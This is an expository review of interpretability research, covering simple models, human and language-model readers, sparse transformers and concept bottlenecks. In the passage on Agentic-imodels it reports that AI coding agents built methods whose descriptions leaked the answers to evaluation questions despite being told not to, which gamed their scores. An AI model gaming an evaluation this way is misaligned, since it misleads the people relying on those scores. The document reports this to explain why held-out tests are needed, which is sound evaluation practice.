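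A sepsis specialist found the tree for predicting who would need a ventilator sensible, since its inputs all concerned breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital puzzled him, because it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues treat this as a useful clue about variables missing from the data. But agreement between the tree and the model was lowest for this outcome, at 81%, so the odd pattern may exist only in the tree. The paper reports such expert opinions but no controlled test of whether the trees helped anyone.

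### What simplicity costs in accuracy

The performance lost by requiring a simple model depends mostly on the data, and it tends to be small for tables with a moderate number of meaningful columns. Weld reports that on such data, additive models with two-input terms performed about as well as neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees.

In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a model that used only bathrooms and floor area was almost exactly as accurate as one that used eight features, and the models explained 82% of the variation in prices. The comparison slightly favours the small model, though, because the experimenters fixed the weights for bathrooms and floor area at the same values in both. An eight-feature model with all its weights fitted freely might have been more accurate.

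Some of the accuracy that seems to be lost to simplicity is lost because the search fails to find the best tree. On Monk1, a small artificial benchmark, Hu and colleagues found a tree that classified every training case correctly, while a method that could build only complete trees reached 91% and included two unnecessary questions. Poor search also explains the average gap of 1–2 points between greedy and optimal trees. Comparing a greedy tree with a neural network will therefore often overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a small tree. The overstatement is usually modest. On most of the seven data sets that Hu and colleagues tried, the older methods fell short of the best tree but often came close.

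On the COMPAS data for 7,215 people, the best tree at λ = 0.005 correctly predicted whether a person would be rearrested 66.9% of the time. The errors may come more from the difficulty of predicting people's behaviour than from the size of the tree, since Rudin's three-rule list matched the accuracy of COMPAS itself on similar data.

Simple models do clearly worse when the useful information lies in combinations of many raw measurements. Wu and colleagues found stand-alone decision trees noticeably less accurate than their penalised networks on medical sequences and speech. Weld concedes that existing readable models perform far worse than deep neural networks on text, sound, images and video, where a model may have millions of inputs.

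In the 2025 results, SPLIT mainly reduces the computation needed for search, which makes it practical to find near-optimal small trees on data sets with hundreds of features. Such data sets had been too large for exact methods. But the results only compare trees with other trees, so a bank can't use them to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a small tree over the best large model available today.

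### Whether the counts track human performance

Several studies support the idea that smaller models are easier to understand. Besides the link that Slack and colleagues found between operations and mistakes, Babbar and colleagues cite one study in which trees with fewer leaves were easier to comprehend and another in which people rated them as more interpretable. In the second study, people also preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves. This preference counts against limiting depth, which most programs for optimal trees do, although ratings are weaker evidence than test scores.

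In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues set out to find which kinds of complexity a search should penalise most. Some of them had timed readers during a search in the 2018 study described earlier. This time the team wrote the models by hand so that they could change one property at a time. Each model was a set of if-then rules that recommended food or medicine for aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

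They ran six experiments with 150 recruits each on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many recruits failed the practice questions, leaving 367 of the 900 in the analysis. Participants had to give a recommendation that fitted the rules, check one that the experimenters supplied, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the answer. The experimenters varied:

- the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5)
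- the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5)
- how often the same condition appeared (2 to 5 times)

A new concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once. For instance, "restless" might mean "pacing or humming". Some models defined the word and used it, while others repeated "pacing or humming" each time.

New concepts slowed people most, by around 20 seconds in total, compared with around 10 seconds for longer explanations and at most a few seconds for repeated conditions. Each extra concept added about 6 seconds and each extra rule about 1 second, so one concept added as much time as five or six rules. The effect of concepts was statistically clear for both food and medicine. The effect of length was clear for only one of them, which was food according to the paper's text but medicine according to its results table. Repetition had no clear effect in either.

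Lage and colleagues found that people were about 8 seconds slower with named concepts in the food experiment and 13 seconds slower in the medicine one. The researchers had expected naming a concept to help, because it shortens the rules. Having to look up a definition may have made the rules harder to scan.

Counting rules would miss most of this difference, since the time readers need for two four-rule models could differ by 20 seconds depending on how many concepts each contains. One remedy is to give a concept six times the weight of a rule. But those weights come from people who used each model once. A loan officer who applies the concept "overstretched borrower" every day will soon stop looking up its definition. The experiment also required people to use every concept to reach the answer, so the concepts added as much time as possible. In Muggleton and colleagues' study of family relations,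 students who recognised the concept behind a program did much better, so a familiar concept may even save time.

More complexity slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate. The experimenters asked participants to put accuracy before speed, and removed those who couldn't do the practice questions. Under a strict time limit, participants might have made more mistakes instead of taking longer.

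The number of features, another common proxy, did worse in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. As the proxy would suggest, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's output. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they were no more likely to follow the model's advice on ordinary apartments than people who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden (p = 0.5), even though they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following the advice more closely would have made them more accurate, because the model's estimates were better on average than their own. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave nearly the same results.

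In both experiments, seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. This harm disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model. It came back in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who saw a warning in red text about the apartment's layout. The first, third and fourth experiments used the same two-feature formula for New York, so any proxy calculated from the formula alone would have given it the same score each time. But people's ability to catch its mistake changed depending on whether they made their own estimates first and whether they saw the warning.

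## Measuring people during the search

A search can avoid depending on a proxy by testing people on some of its candidates as it runs. Suppose a bank has 500 accurate decision trees for loans and wants each of nine loan officers to answer eight questions about every tree. At 30 seconds a question, this would take 300 hours of the officers' time. Testing only ten trees would take six hours, but the bank would have to choose those ten well.

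### Timing readers

In their 2018 study, Lage and colleagues looked for the model with the highest p(X|M) × p(M), the product of fit and interpretability introduced earlier. Because a computer can calculate fit without readers, they first trained many models and discarded those below an accuracy threshold. They then tested only the remaining models with readers.

Lage and colleagues trained 500 decision trees for each of three data sets: an artificial one (with an accuracy threshold of 90%), one describing edible and poisonous mushrooms (95%), and one from a census that recorded whether people earned more than $50,000 a year (80%). They varied the trees by choosing settings at random, such as a maximum depth between one and seven questions. For a fourth data set, on types of forest, they trained 250 neural networks with a threshold of 75%.

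They scored a model M on an input x by the time people took to predict its output:

score(x, M) = longest time allowed − average time taken

A model scored zero if people took longer than the limit to work through it. For example, with a limit of 60 seconds, a tree that people worked through in 20 seconds would score 40. Averaging the score over several inputs gives an estimate of p(M), up to a constant.

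Nobody can work through a large neural network by hand, so the method times people on a small decision tree instead. The tree is fitted to imitate the network around one input and agrees with it on at least 90% of held-back points. Because the tree is only an approximation, it carries the risks described earlier for post-hoc explanations. Lage and colleagues tried this version only in simulations.

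To decide which model to test next, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from similar cases and also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. Two trees counted as similar if they gave similar importance to the same features. In each round, the search picked the untested model with the lowest value of

estimated response time − κ × uncertainty

with κ (kappa) set to 1. Suppose the estimate for one tree is 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and for another it is 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 8. The values are 18 and 15, so people test the second tree, which might turn out to be much faster. If they actually take 30 seconds, the estimates for similar trees rise, and the next round will probably try a different kind of tree. The search stopped after ten rounds.

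Before recruiting anyone, Lage and colleagues ran simulations that replaced human response time with one of four proxies: the number of nodes in the tree, the number of features it used, the average path length, and the average number of different features on a path. The best model by one proxy could rank very badly by another, so a designer who optimises the wrong proxy may miss the models that readers would find easiest.

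In the simulations, measuring the right quantity on a small sample of inputs also picked better models than measuring the wrong one accurately. This is a good argument for using people even though their answers are noisy. But the only noise in the simulations came from the choice of inputs, while real readers also differ from one another and from one day to the next.

The readers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. Seven of them worked on the census trees and nine on the mushroom trees, answering eight questions about each tree. Their average response times fell as the search went on, to about the same level as for the trees that did best on the proxies. The search ended with a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features on the census data. It had no access to these counts, so the result suggests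 that different proxies suit different data sets.

With so few readers, none of the differences in response time were statistically significant. The same people also took part in every round, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. To check this, one person took the same quiz ten times and became only about two seconds faster, a small gain compared with the differences between models. But one person's results can't show how much practice helped the others.

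The score also counted only speed, so a tree that led people quickly to the wrong answer would have scored well. This probably made little difference here, since accuracy stayed above 85%. A more serious limit is that the search didn't test whether readers could catch a model's mistakes. Researchers who build models may also prefer different trees than loan officers do.

Lage and colleagues originally hoped to recruit readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They couldn't easily bring the same workers back, so every new tree would have needed new people, and people varied too much. In a pilot, 33 workers took an average of 31.6 seconds on a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 others took 30.9 seconds on a tree with long paths. The standard error of that 0.7-second difference is about 3.8 seconds, so the pilot would probably have missed even a true difference of five seconds.

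A complete search with groups of this size would have cost around $1,000. A bank could afford that, but halving the standard error would take four times as many workers. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model, who are likely to be more patient and more familiar with the task. A bank could also ask the same officers to take part in every round, which would be hard to arrange with anonymous crowd workers.

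### Learning a readability score from a survey

Another way to save readers' time is to test people once, learn to predict their answers, and use the predictions in many later searches. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) did this for symbolic regression.

Virgolin and colleagues generated 1,000 formulas at random and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Half the questions tested simulatability. In one, people had to choose the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, which is about −41. The other half tested understanding of how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined. Each person answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers publicised the survey among university departments and on social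 media, and collected 2,672 answers from 334 people in about 35 days.

They grouped the answers by four properties of the formula and gave each group a score:

score = share of correct answers × average confidence

with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If people answered 90% of the questions about a group of formulas correctly, with an average confidence of two-thirds, the score would be 60%. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, Virgolin and colleagues had 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear model:

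predicted score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots. A nesting is one such operation applied directly to another, as in sin(cos(x)). The model explained about half the variation in groups left out of the fitting.

Adding another variable to a sum lowers the predicted score by only 0.9 points, because it adds two symbols and one operation. Putting a sine around an existing cosine lowers it by 8.6 points, although it adds only one symbol. A search guided by the same survey could therefore accept a longer formula to avoid a nested one.

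Virgolin and colleagues used the predicted score as the second objective in an evolutionary search, alongside accuracy. The program kept a population of 1,000 formulas for 100 generations and returned a Pareto front. For comparison, they ran the same search with the number of symbols as the second objective. In one run on data about heating buildings, the middle of each front contained a formula of roughly the same length:

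| Second objective | Formula found | Symbols | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of symbols | exp(exp(sin(x₄))) − x₇ | 6 | 56.7 |
| Learned score | −3.235 × x₅ − x₇ − x₃ | 7 | 76.2 |

Most readers would probably find the second formula easier, despite the extra symbol. The pair also shows that formulas of nearly the same length can have very different structures.

They repeated the comparison 50 times on each of 13 data sets. Near the most accurate end of the front, the learned score led to significantly lower error on new data for nine of the 13. These four data sets show the range of results. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

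| Data set | Error with learned score | Error with symbol count | Symbols with each | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 0.085 | 0.132 | 13 and 8 | Yes |
| Airfoil | 0.519 | 0.586 | 13 and 5 | Yes |
| Boston house prices | 0.287 | 0.338 | 9 and 4 | No |
| Artificial benchmark (Vladislavleva 4) | 0.536 | 0.563 | 9 and 8 | No |

Virgolin and colleagues designed the score to measure readability, so they had no reason to expect better accuracy. They think accuracy improved because the population was more varied, which makes the search less likely to get stuck early. The learned score depends on four properties instead of one, so more formulas survive because no other formula beats them on both objectives. Another likely reason is that the learned score penalizes ordinary arithmetic so lightly that longer formulas survive. The comparison matched formulas by their relative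 position on two different fronts, not by how easy people found them.

The main gap in the evidence is that nobody tested readers on the formulas the search produced. Virgolin and colleagues judged by inspection that these were at least as easy to interpret as the ones from the size-based search. The search also used exponentials and logarithms, which the survey had not included, so the predicted score for the first formula in the table above is partly a guess. The score measures confidence as well as understanding, so a formula would count as hard to read if people answered questions about it correctly but hesitantly. That may be sensible if hesitant users would make mistakes at work.

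### Searching for a text that helps people predict

Lage and colleagues asked people to predict what a model would output. Imitative generalisation, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2020 under the name "learning the prior", instead searches for something that helps people predict the data themselves. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version using the example of identifying dog breeds.

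Suppose every husky in the training photos is standing on snow. A neural network may learn to answer "husky" whenever the bottom of the photo is white, and will then fail on huskies standing on grass. A rule about the dog's appearance would fit the training data equally well. But a person would find the snow rule implausible, even without knowing what a husky looks like.

The search therefore looks for a text z, such as a set of instructions for labelling dogs, that maximises

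log P(z) + the sum over all training photos of log P(y | x, z)

Both probabilities come from people's judgements. P(z) is how plausible they find the instructions before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the correct label y for photo x, assuming the instructions are true.

For example, one text could describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another could describe it as any dog in a photo whose lower half is white. Suppose there are 100 training photos, and people given either text assign the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each photo. The sum is then 100 × ln 0.9, or −10.5, for both texts. If people give the first text a prior probability of one in a thousand and the second one in a million, the first term is −6.9 for the first text and −13.8 for the second. The totals are −17.4 and −24.4, so the search selects the first text.

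The data can still outweigh people's sense of what is plausible. If people who read the snow text gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, the text's total would rise to −14.8, and the search would select it. The plausibility term doesn't grow with the number of photos, so on a large data set even a slight advantage per photo could decide the result. This is appropriate when the training photos are representative, but it means the plausibility term offers less protection when they all share the same misleading background.

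Comprehensibility affects both terms. People are unlikely to find a text plausible if they can't make sense of it, and they can't use it to label photos either. The second term resembles Michie's ultra-strong criterion, because it depends on how well people do a task using what the machine has found. An explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't help anyone identify dogs would gain nothing from that term.

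Since people can't judge every text on every photo, the method trains networks to imitate their judgements and guide the search. People keep supplying new judgements as the search moves to new texts. Once the search has found the best text, people use it to label a sample of the new photos, including some of huskies on grass. A final network learns from these labels and labels the remaining photos. People have already generalised from snow to grass, so this network only has to imitate them on the kind of photos it was trained on.

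Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm and identifies several difficulties. People can't give sensible probabilities for a long set of instructions, so she suggests asking them to compare two texts instead. Gradient steps also can't improve a text the way they can improve a network's weights. One possible remedy is to have people suggest hypotheses and train a model to imitate them.

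Barnes thinks the biggest problem with text is that some knowledge may be very hard to put into words. Someone can learn to recognise dog breeds from examples without being able to explain how, and instructions for predicting how proteins fold might be far harder to write. Even if such a text existed, it might be too long for anyone to read. She hopes AI assistants could help people find and use the relevant parts, but then the result would also depend on the assistants being reliable.

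Alternatively, z could be a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use the ear detector without understanding how it processes pixels. But the search could label a snow detector as a husky detector and do equally well on the training photos. To catch this, people would have to notice that the wiring didn't fit the label, for example because the ear, fur and tail detectors had no influence on the supposed husky detector.

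To get the readable version instead of an ordinary network, a developer would have to accept a harder search and perhaps lower accuracy. To match the network's accuracy, z may need to contain about as much information as the network's weights, and it could then be just as hard to understand.

Barnes compares the method with microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, extract what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without running the network. Both depend on the knowledge having a form that people can understand. Microscope AI looks for that form after training, while imitative generalisation searches for knowledge that is already in that form.

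### Language models as simulated readers

Researchers have also used general-purpose language models in place of human readers. These models can answer thousands of questions during a search, and nobody has to train them on people's answers first.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the reader in a search for new kinds of prediction model. The search used Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a language model write and run code. In each round, the coding program changed the method for building a prediction model and then received two scores. The first was accuracy on 65 data sets. The second was the share of 43 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, could answer after reading only a printed description of the fitted model. Examples included what the model would predict for a given input and which input would produce a given output.

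Nine runs produced 467 new methods, which Singh and colleagues tested on another 157 questions that the coding programs had not seen. One method, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as TabPFN, a neural network for tables. GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of the new questions about HingeEBM, 17% about TabPFN, and 69% about ordinary linear regression, which predicted much less accurately than HingeEBM.

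Singh and colleagues found that some of the methods had scored well because their printed descriptions often contained the answers to the 43 questions, even though the coding programs had been told not to include them. These methods did much worse on the new questions, which exposed the problem. Any search that uses a simulated reader therefore needs a separate set of questions for the final test.

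HingeEBM's high score raises a different concern, because its printed equation only approximates the model that makes the predictions. The equation summarises each input's effect as a single slope, while the model uses a more detailed function, and the slope does not show where the two differ. The questions were about small artificial data sets and allowed some numerical error, so they may not reveal how far the equation departs from the model on real data.

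A simulated reader can also do well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which a language model predicts a text classifier's outputs. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several data sets, a language model that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

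Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In one test, the classifier decided whether a short biography described a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. One explanation method associated dentists with "dentistry" and "teeth", and another gave words such as "professor" and "faculty". The simulated reader's average score was 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling it to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most on difficult tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, where the reader could rely less on its own answer.

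ConSim, an earlier version of this test from 2025, tried to prevent the shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues showed that this introduces another shortcut. An "explanation" that only told the reader Class_0 meant surgeon scored higher than every real explanation method they compared it with. They recommend including such a baseline and testing more of the classifier's mistakes. They also recommend using several language models as readers, because explanations brought small gains for three of the four models they tried, but not for the fourth.

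Neither study shows that language models understand explanations in the way people do. Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two other language models and found correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between their scores, but this shows only that the three models agree. They acknowledge that it is unclear how well their measure reflects human understanding, since they aimed to make models readable for AI systems. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) examines simulated participants in product design research and argues that existing studies suggest these participants do not predict human behaviour accurately.

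Language models and people may differ in which kinds of model they understand best. GPT-4o answered slightly more questions correctly about linear regression than about a tree with eight leaves, whereas people in Slack and colleagues' study did much better with trees than with logistic regression. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Format matters too, because a doctor can take in an additive model's curve for age at a glance, but a language model that reads only text would get a long table of numbers.

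Explanations that adapt to the reader are even harder to test by simulation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation, adjusting to what each person seems to know. They point out that this method is hard to evaluate because the person's replies become part of it. A simulated person who asked different questions than a real one would receive a different explanation.

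A bank could still use a simulated loan officer to narrow its 500 trees to 20, then time real officers on those. It should also give the officers a few trees that the simulation rejected. If they found the rejected trees just as easy, the bank would know that the simulated officer was discarding good candidates.

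## Neural networks trained to have understandable internals

The loan officers in the last example could judge decision trees because a small tree fits on a page. For text, sound and images, such readable models perform far worse than neural networks. The alternative is to train a neural network whose inner workings are easier to follow. Tree regularisation only made a network's outputs easier for a tree to imitate, but two other methods change the network itself. One removes most of its connections, and the other calculates its predictions from variables that people have named.

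### Removing most of the connections

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that keep a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and update the lists layer by layer. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others and often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause of these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more ideas than it has units by spreading each idea over many units and reusing those units for other ideas.

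In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by training small transformers on Python code with almost all the weights at zero. After each gradient step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. They kept every weight at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Units with so few connections can't easily represent a concept jointly with hundreds of others. The method restricts the candidate models, as a limit on leaves restricts decision trees, and uses the number of non-zero weights as its proxy for comprehensibility.

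To test whether the restriction helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they ran a second search for the smallest circuit in the network that could do it, freezing the units outside the circuit at their average output and minimising a combination of errors and circuit size. They compared sparse models with dense ones, which have no limit on non-zero weights. Among models that predicted code equally well overall, the sparse ones had circuits about 16 times smaller.

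One circuit determines how to close a piece of quoted text. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first layer gives a positive output for either kind of mark. Another gives a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one.
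2. Later in the network, an attention head moves information between tokens. It compares a number from the current token, the query, with a number from each earlier token, the key, and gives most weight to the tokens where the match is strongest. The first neuron supplies the key, so the head picks out the opening mark.
3. The second neuron supplies the value that the head copies to the current token. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

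Gao and colleagues tested the circuits for their tasks by freezing units at their average values. The models still did the tasks when they froze everything outside the circuits, but performance fell badly when they froze only the circuits. They warn that this is an imperfect test of faithfulness. It is still much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the models use the parts in the explanation to do the tasks.

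Researchers had already found neurons for quotes and brackets in 2015 and 2016, in ordinary networks of an older type, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the sparse model, a person can also follow the path from such a neuron to the output. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

Understanding a second circuit lets a reader predict its mistakes. The circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Because it uses an average instead of a count, it should wrongly predict one bracket when a nested list is long. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over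 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, which failed on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment above the list. Long nested lists also caused dense models of similar ability to fail. The researchers therefore passed the test proposed earlier for knowing why a model works, because they could name conditions under which it would stop working.

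The readers in this study were interpretability researchers who spent about a day on each circuit and could run experiments on the model. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand. Even the bracket circuit was less tidy than its description suggests. The six channels described have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts of the circuit left out of the description have another 1,217. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly interpretable. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the average circuit size over 20 tasks is a proxy, and nobody has measured how well it predicts what a reader can do.

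### What sparsity costs

Fewer non-zero weights make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both at once by making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. A larger network offers more places to put each connection, so each unit needs fewer connections. However, they have not gone beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

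Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software might narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close. They consider training the most capable models this way infeasible, and instead hope to build a series of sparse models for study, up to the capability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

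Such models would be more useful if their circuits also occurred in ordinary models. As a first test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two edits to a four-layer model show only that the sparse and dense models share some signals, which doesn't establish that they compute in the same way.

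A capable model may also do complicated things in ways that have no simple description. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and results on tasks as small as closing a quotation mark can't rule it out.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something different elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a short explanation that holds for all the text a model normally processes. Their tests included a sparse code model from Gao and colleagues.

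The researchers set one weight to zero, recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and gave them to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a small Python function with a one-line description. For one weight, the affected passages clustered around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

To score a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied and calculated

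recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight everywhere raises it to 2.010. If switching the weight on only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, recovery is 0.9, so the rule covers most of the places where the weight matters. If switching it on only where the rule does not apply gives a loss of 2.009, recovery is 0.1, so the weight has little effect there. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

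A rule could also pass by fitting chance patterns in the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rescored each rule on new text. In their strictest test, a weight passed only if its average score over ten new samples was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
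| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. On the strictest test, whose results are the safest to use, the sparse model has about six times as large a share of interpretable weights as the other. The percentages cover only non-zero weights, so a sparse model's many zeros don't inflate them. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the table's columns.

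Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to explain, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short rule that passes. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the sparse models' predictions have one. Some of the weights without a passing rule may make sense only as part of a group. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. A language model wrote the rules, and nobody tested whether people could use them.

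### Calculating predictions from named concepts

A concept bottleneck fixes what its units mean before training, whereas weight-sparse training leaves people to work out what each unit means afterward. Madsen and colleagues trace the method to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues, in which a network first estimates a set of named variables and a second stage predicts the answer from those variables alone.

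Suppose a bank's network processes loan applications written as letters. It estimates from 0 to 1 whether the applicant has missed payments, large debts and a steady income, and then calculates

risk = 0.5 × missed payments + 0.4 × large debts − 0.3 × steady income

An applicant with estimates of 1, 0.5 and 1 has a risk of 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the letter shows that he never missed a payment, a loan officer can change the first estimate to 0, which lowers his risk to −0.1. To train this network, the bank needs letters that someone has labelled with the three concepts and with whether the applicant repaid. The search then minimises errors in both the concepts and the final prediction.

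A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a fault known as concept leakage. The "sports" variable mentioned earlier, for example, also encoded gender. Similarly, among applicants with large debts, the network might score the "large debts" concept at 0.97 for women and 0.93 for men. The officer would read both numbers as "has large debts", but the second stage could use the difference to treat men and women differently. If this improves the final predictions, training will reinforce it.

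Koh and colleagues guarded against leakage by training the first stage separately and training the second stage on the true labels, so the second stage could not learn from hidden information in the estimates. But when the bank uses the model on a new letter, it has no true labels, and the second stage has to rely on estimates, which it was not trained on.

### How Steerling-8B works

Early concept bottleneck models classified cases using a limited set of concepts. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs described in August 2026, is a language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts.

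No existing list of concepts suited every kind of text, so one was built automatically. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, and merged near-duplicates. Each remaining cluster was then given a name and description. With some extra labels for tone and similar properties, the final library contained 33,732 concepts, such as "gradient descent optimization". A smaller network then labelled the 11 billion passages of the training text.

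The concepts enter just before the output. An ordinary transformer ends with a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from which it calculates a score for each possible next token. Steerling splits the hidden state into three parts, so that

score of a token = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The unnamed concepts are about 100,000 variables that training creates without labels. Each concept contributes its strength in the passage multiplied by a number for how much it favours the token. If named concepts contribute 3.6, unnamed concepts 1.8 and the residual 0.6, these add up to a score of 6.0 for the token. Setting a named concept that contributed 2.0 to zero, with the other parts held fixed, lowers the score to 4.0.

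This exactness proves less than it may seem to, because the residual is by definition whatever remains after subtracting the concepts. The three parts would add up just as exactly if the concepts were random. The training therefore has to make the concepts useful, and it minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model restores tokens that the training program has hidden.
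- The concept loss measures how well the named concepts match the labels on each passage.
- The reconstruction loss measures how much of the hidden state remains after both kinds of concept, so lowering it shrinks the residual.
- The independence loss is high when the unnamed concepts repeat information from the named ones.

The labels apply to whole passages, while the model estimates concepts token by token. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training also randomly removes parts of the residual to reduce the model's dependence on it.

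Madsen and colleagues made these choices to meet their five conditions for inherent interpretability, introduced earlier.

| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation help to compute the output | Concepts are terms in the sum that gives the score |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a tolerance ξ | A concept's contribution equals the effect of removing it from the sum |
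| Validity | Training included changes of that kind | Training hides tokens, so a missing token is a familiar input |
| Interpretation | Each description matches what its variable encodes | The concept loss ties variables to labels |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a share ζ of the prediction | Training penalises and partly removes the residual |

The need for validity is why Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens, rather than a model that only predicts the next token. A tester can measure how much an input word matters by replacing it with the marker for a hidden token, which appeared many times in the model's training.

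After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model's writing towards a concept by adding that concept's vector to earlier layers. This often failed with less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. They concluded that training had never included such additions, so they added a short phase that did. On a test with 72 concepts, scores given by a language model then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2 for the presence of the intended concept, and from 0.97 to 1.06 for the quality of the text. Before the extra training, naming the concept in the prompt had given a lower score for presence (0.91) but much better text (1.59).

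### How much the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding the absolute values of the score's three parts and taking the share that comes from concepts. In the example with a score of 6.0, the share is 5.4 / 6.0 = 90%. Steerling's average coverage was 88% before they trained it to follow instructions and 89% afterwards.

The figure counts the unnamed concepts as explained, though the library has no names for them. It can also be high when the residual determines the result. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 10 / 11, or 91%, but they cancel out and the final score equals the residual. A better measure for readers would be how accurately the named concepts alone predict the next token.

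Madsen and colleagues considered removing the residual, which would have raised the measure to 100%, but kept it because the model's performance fell too much without it. This suggests that the concepts, even including the unnamed ones, don't capture everything the model's performance depends on.

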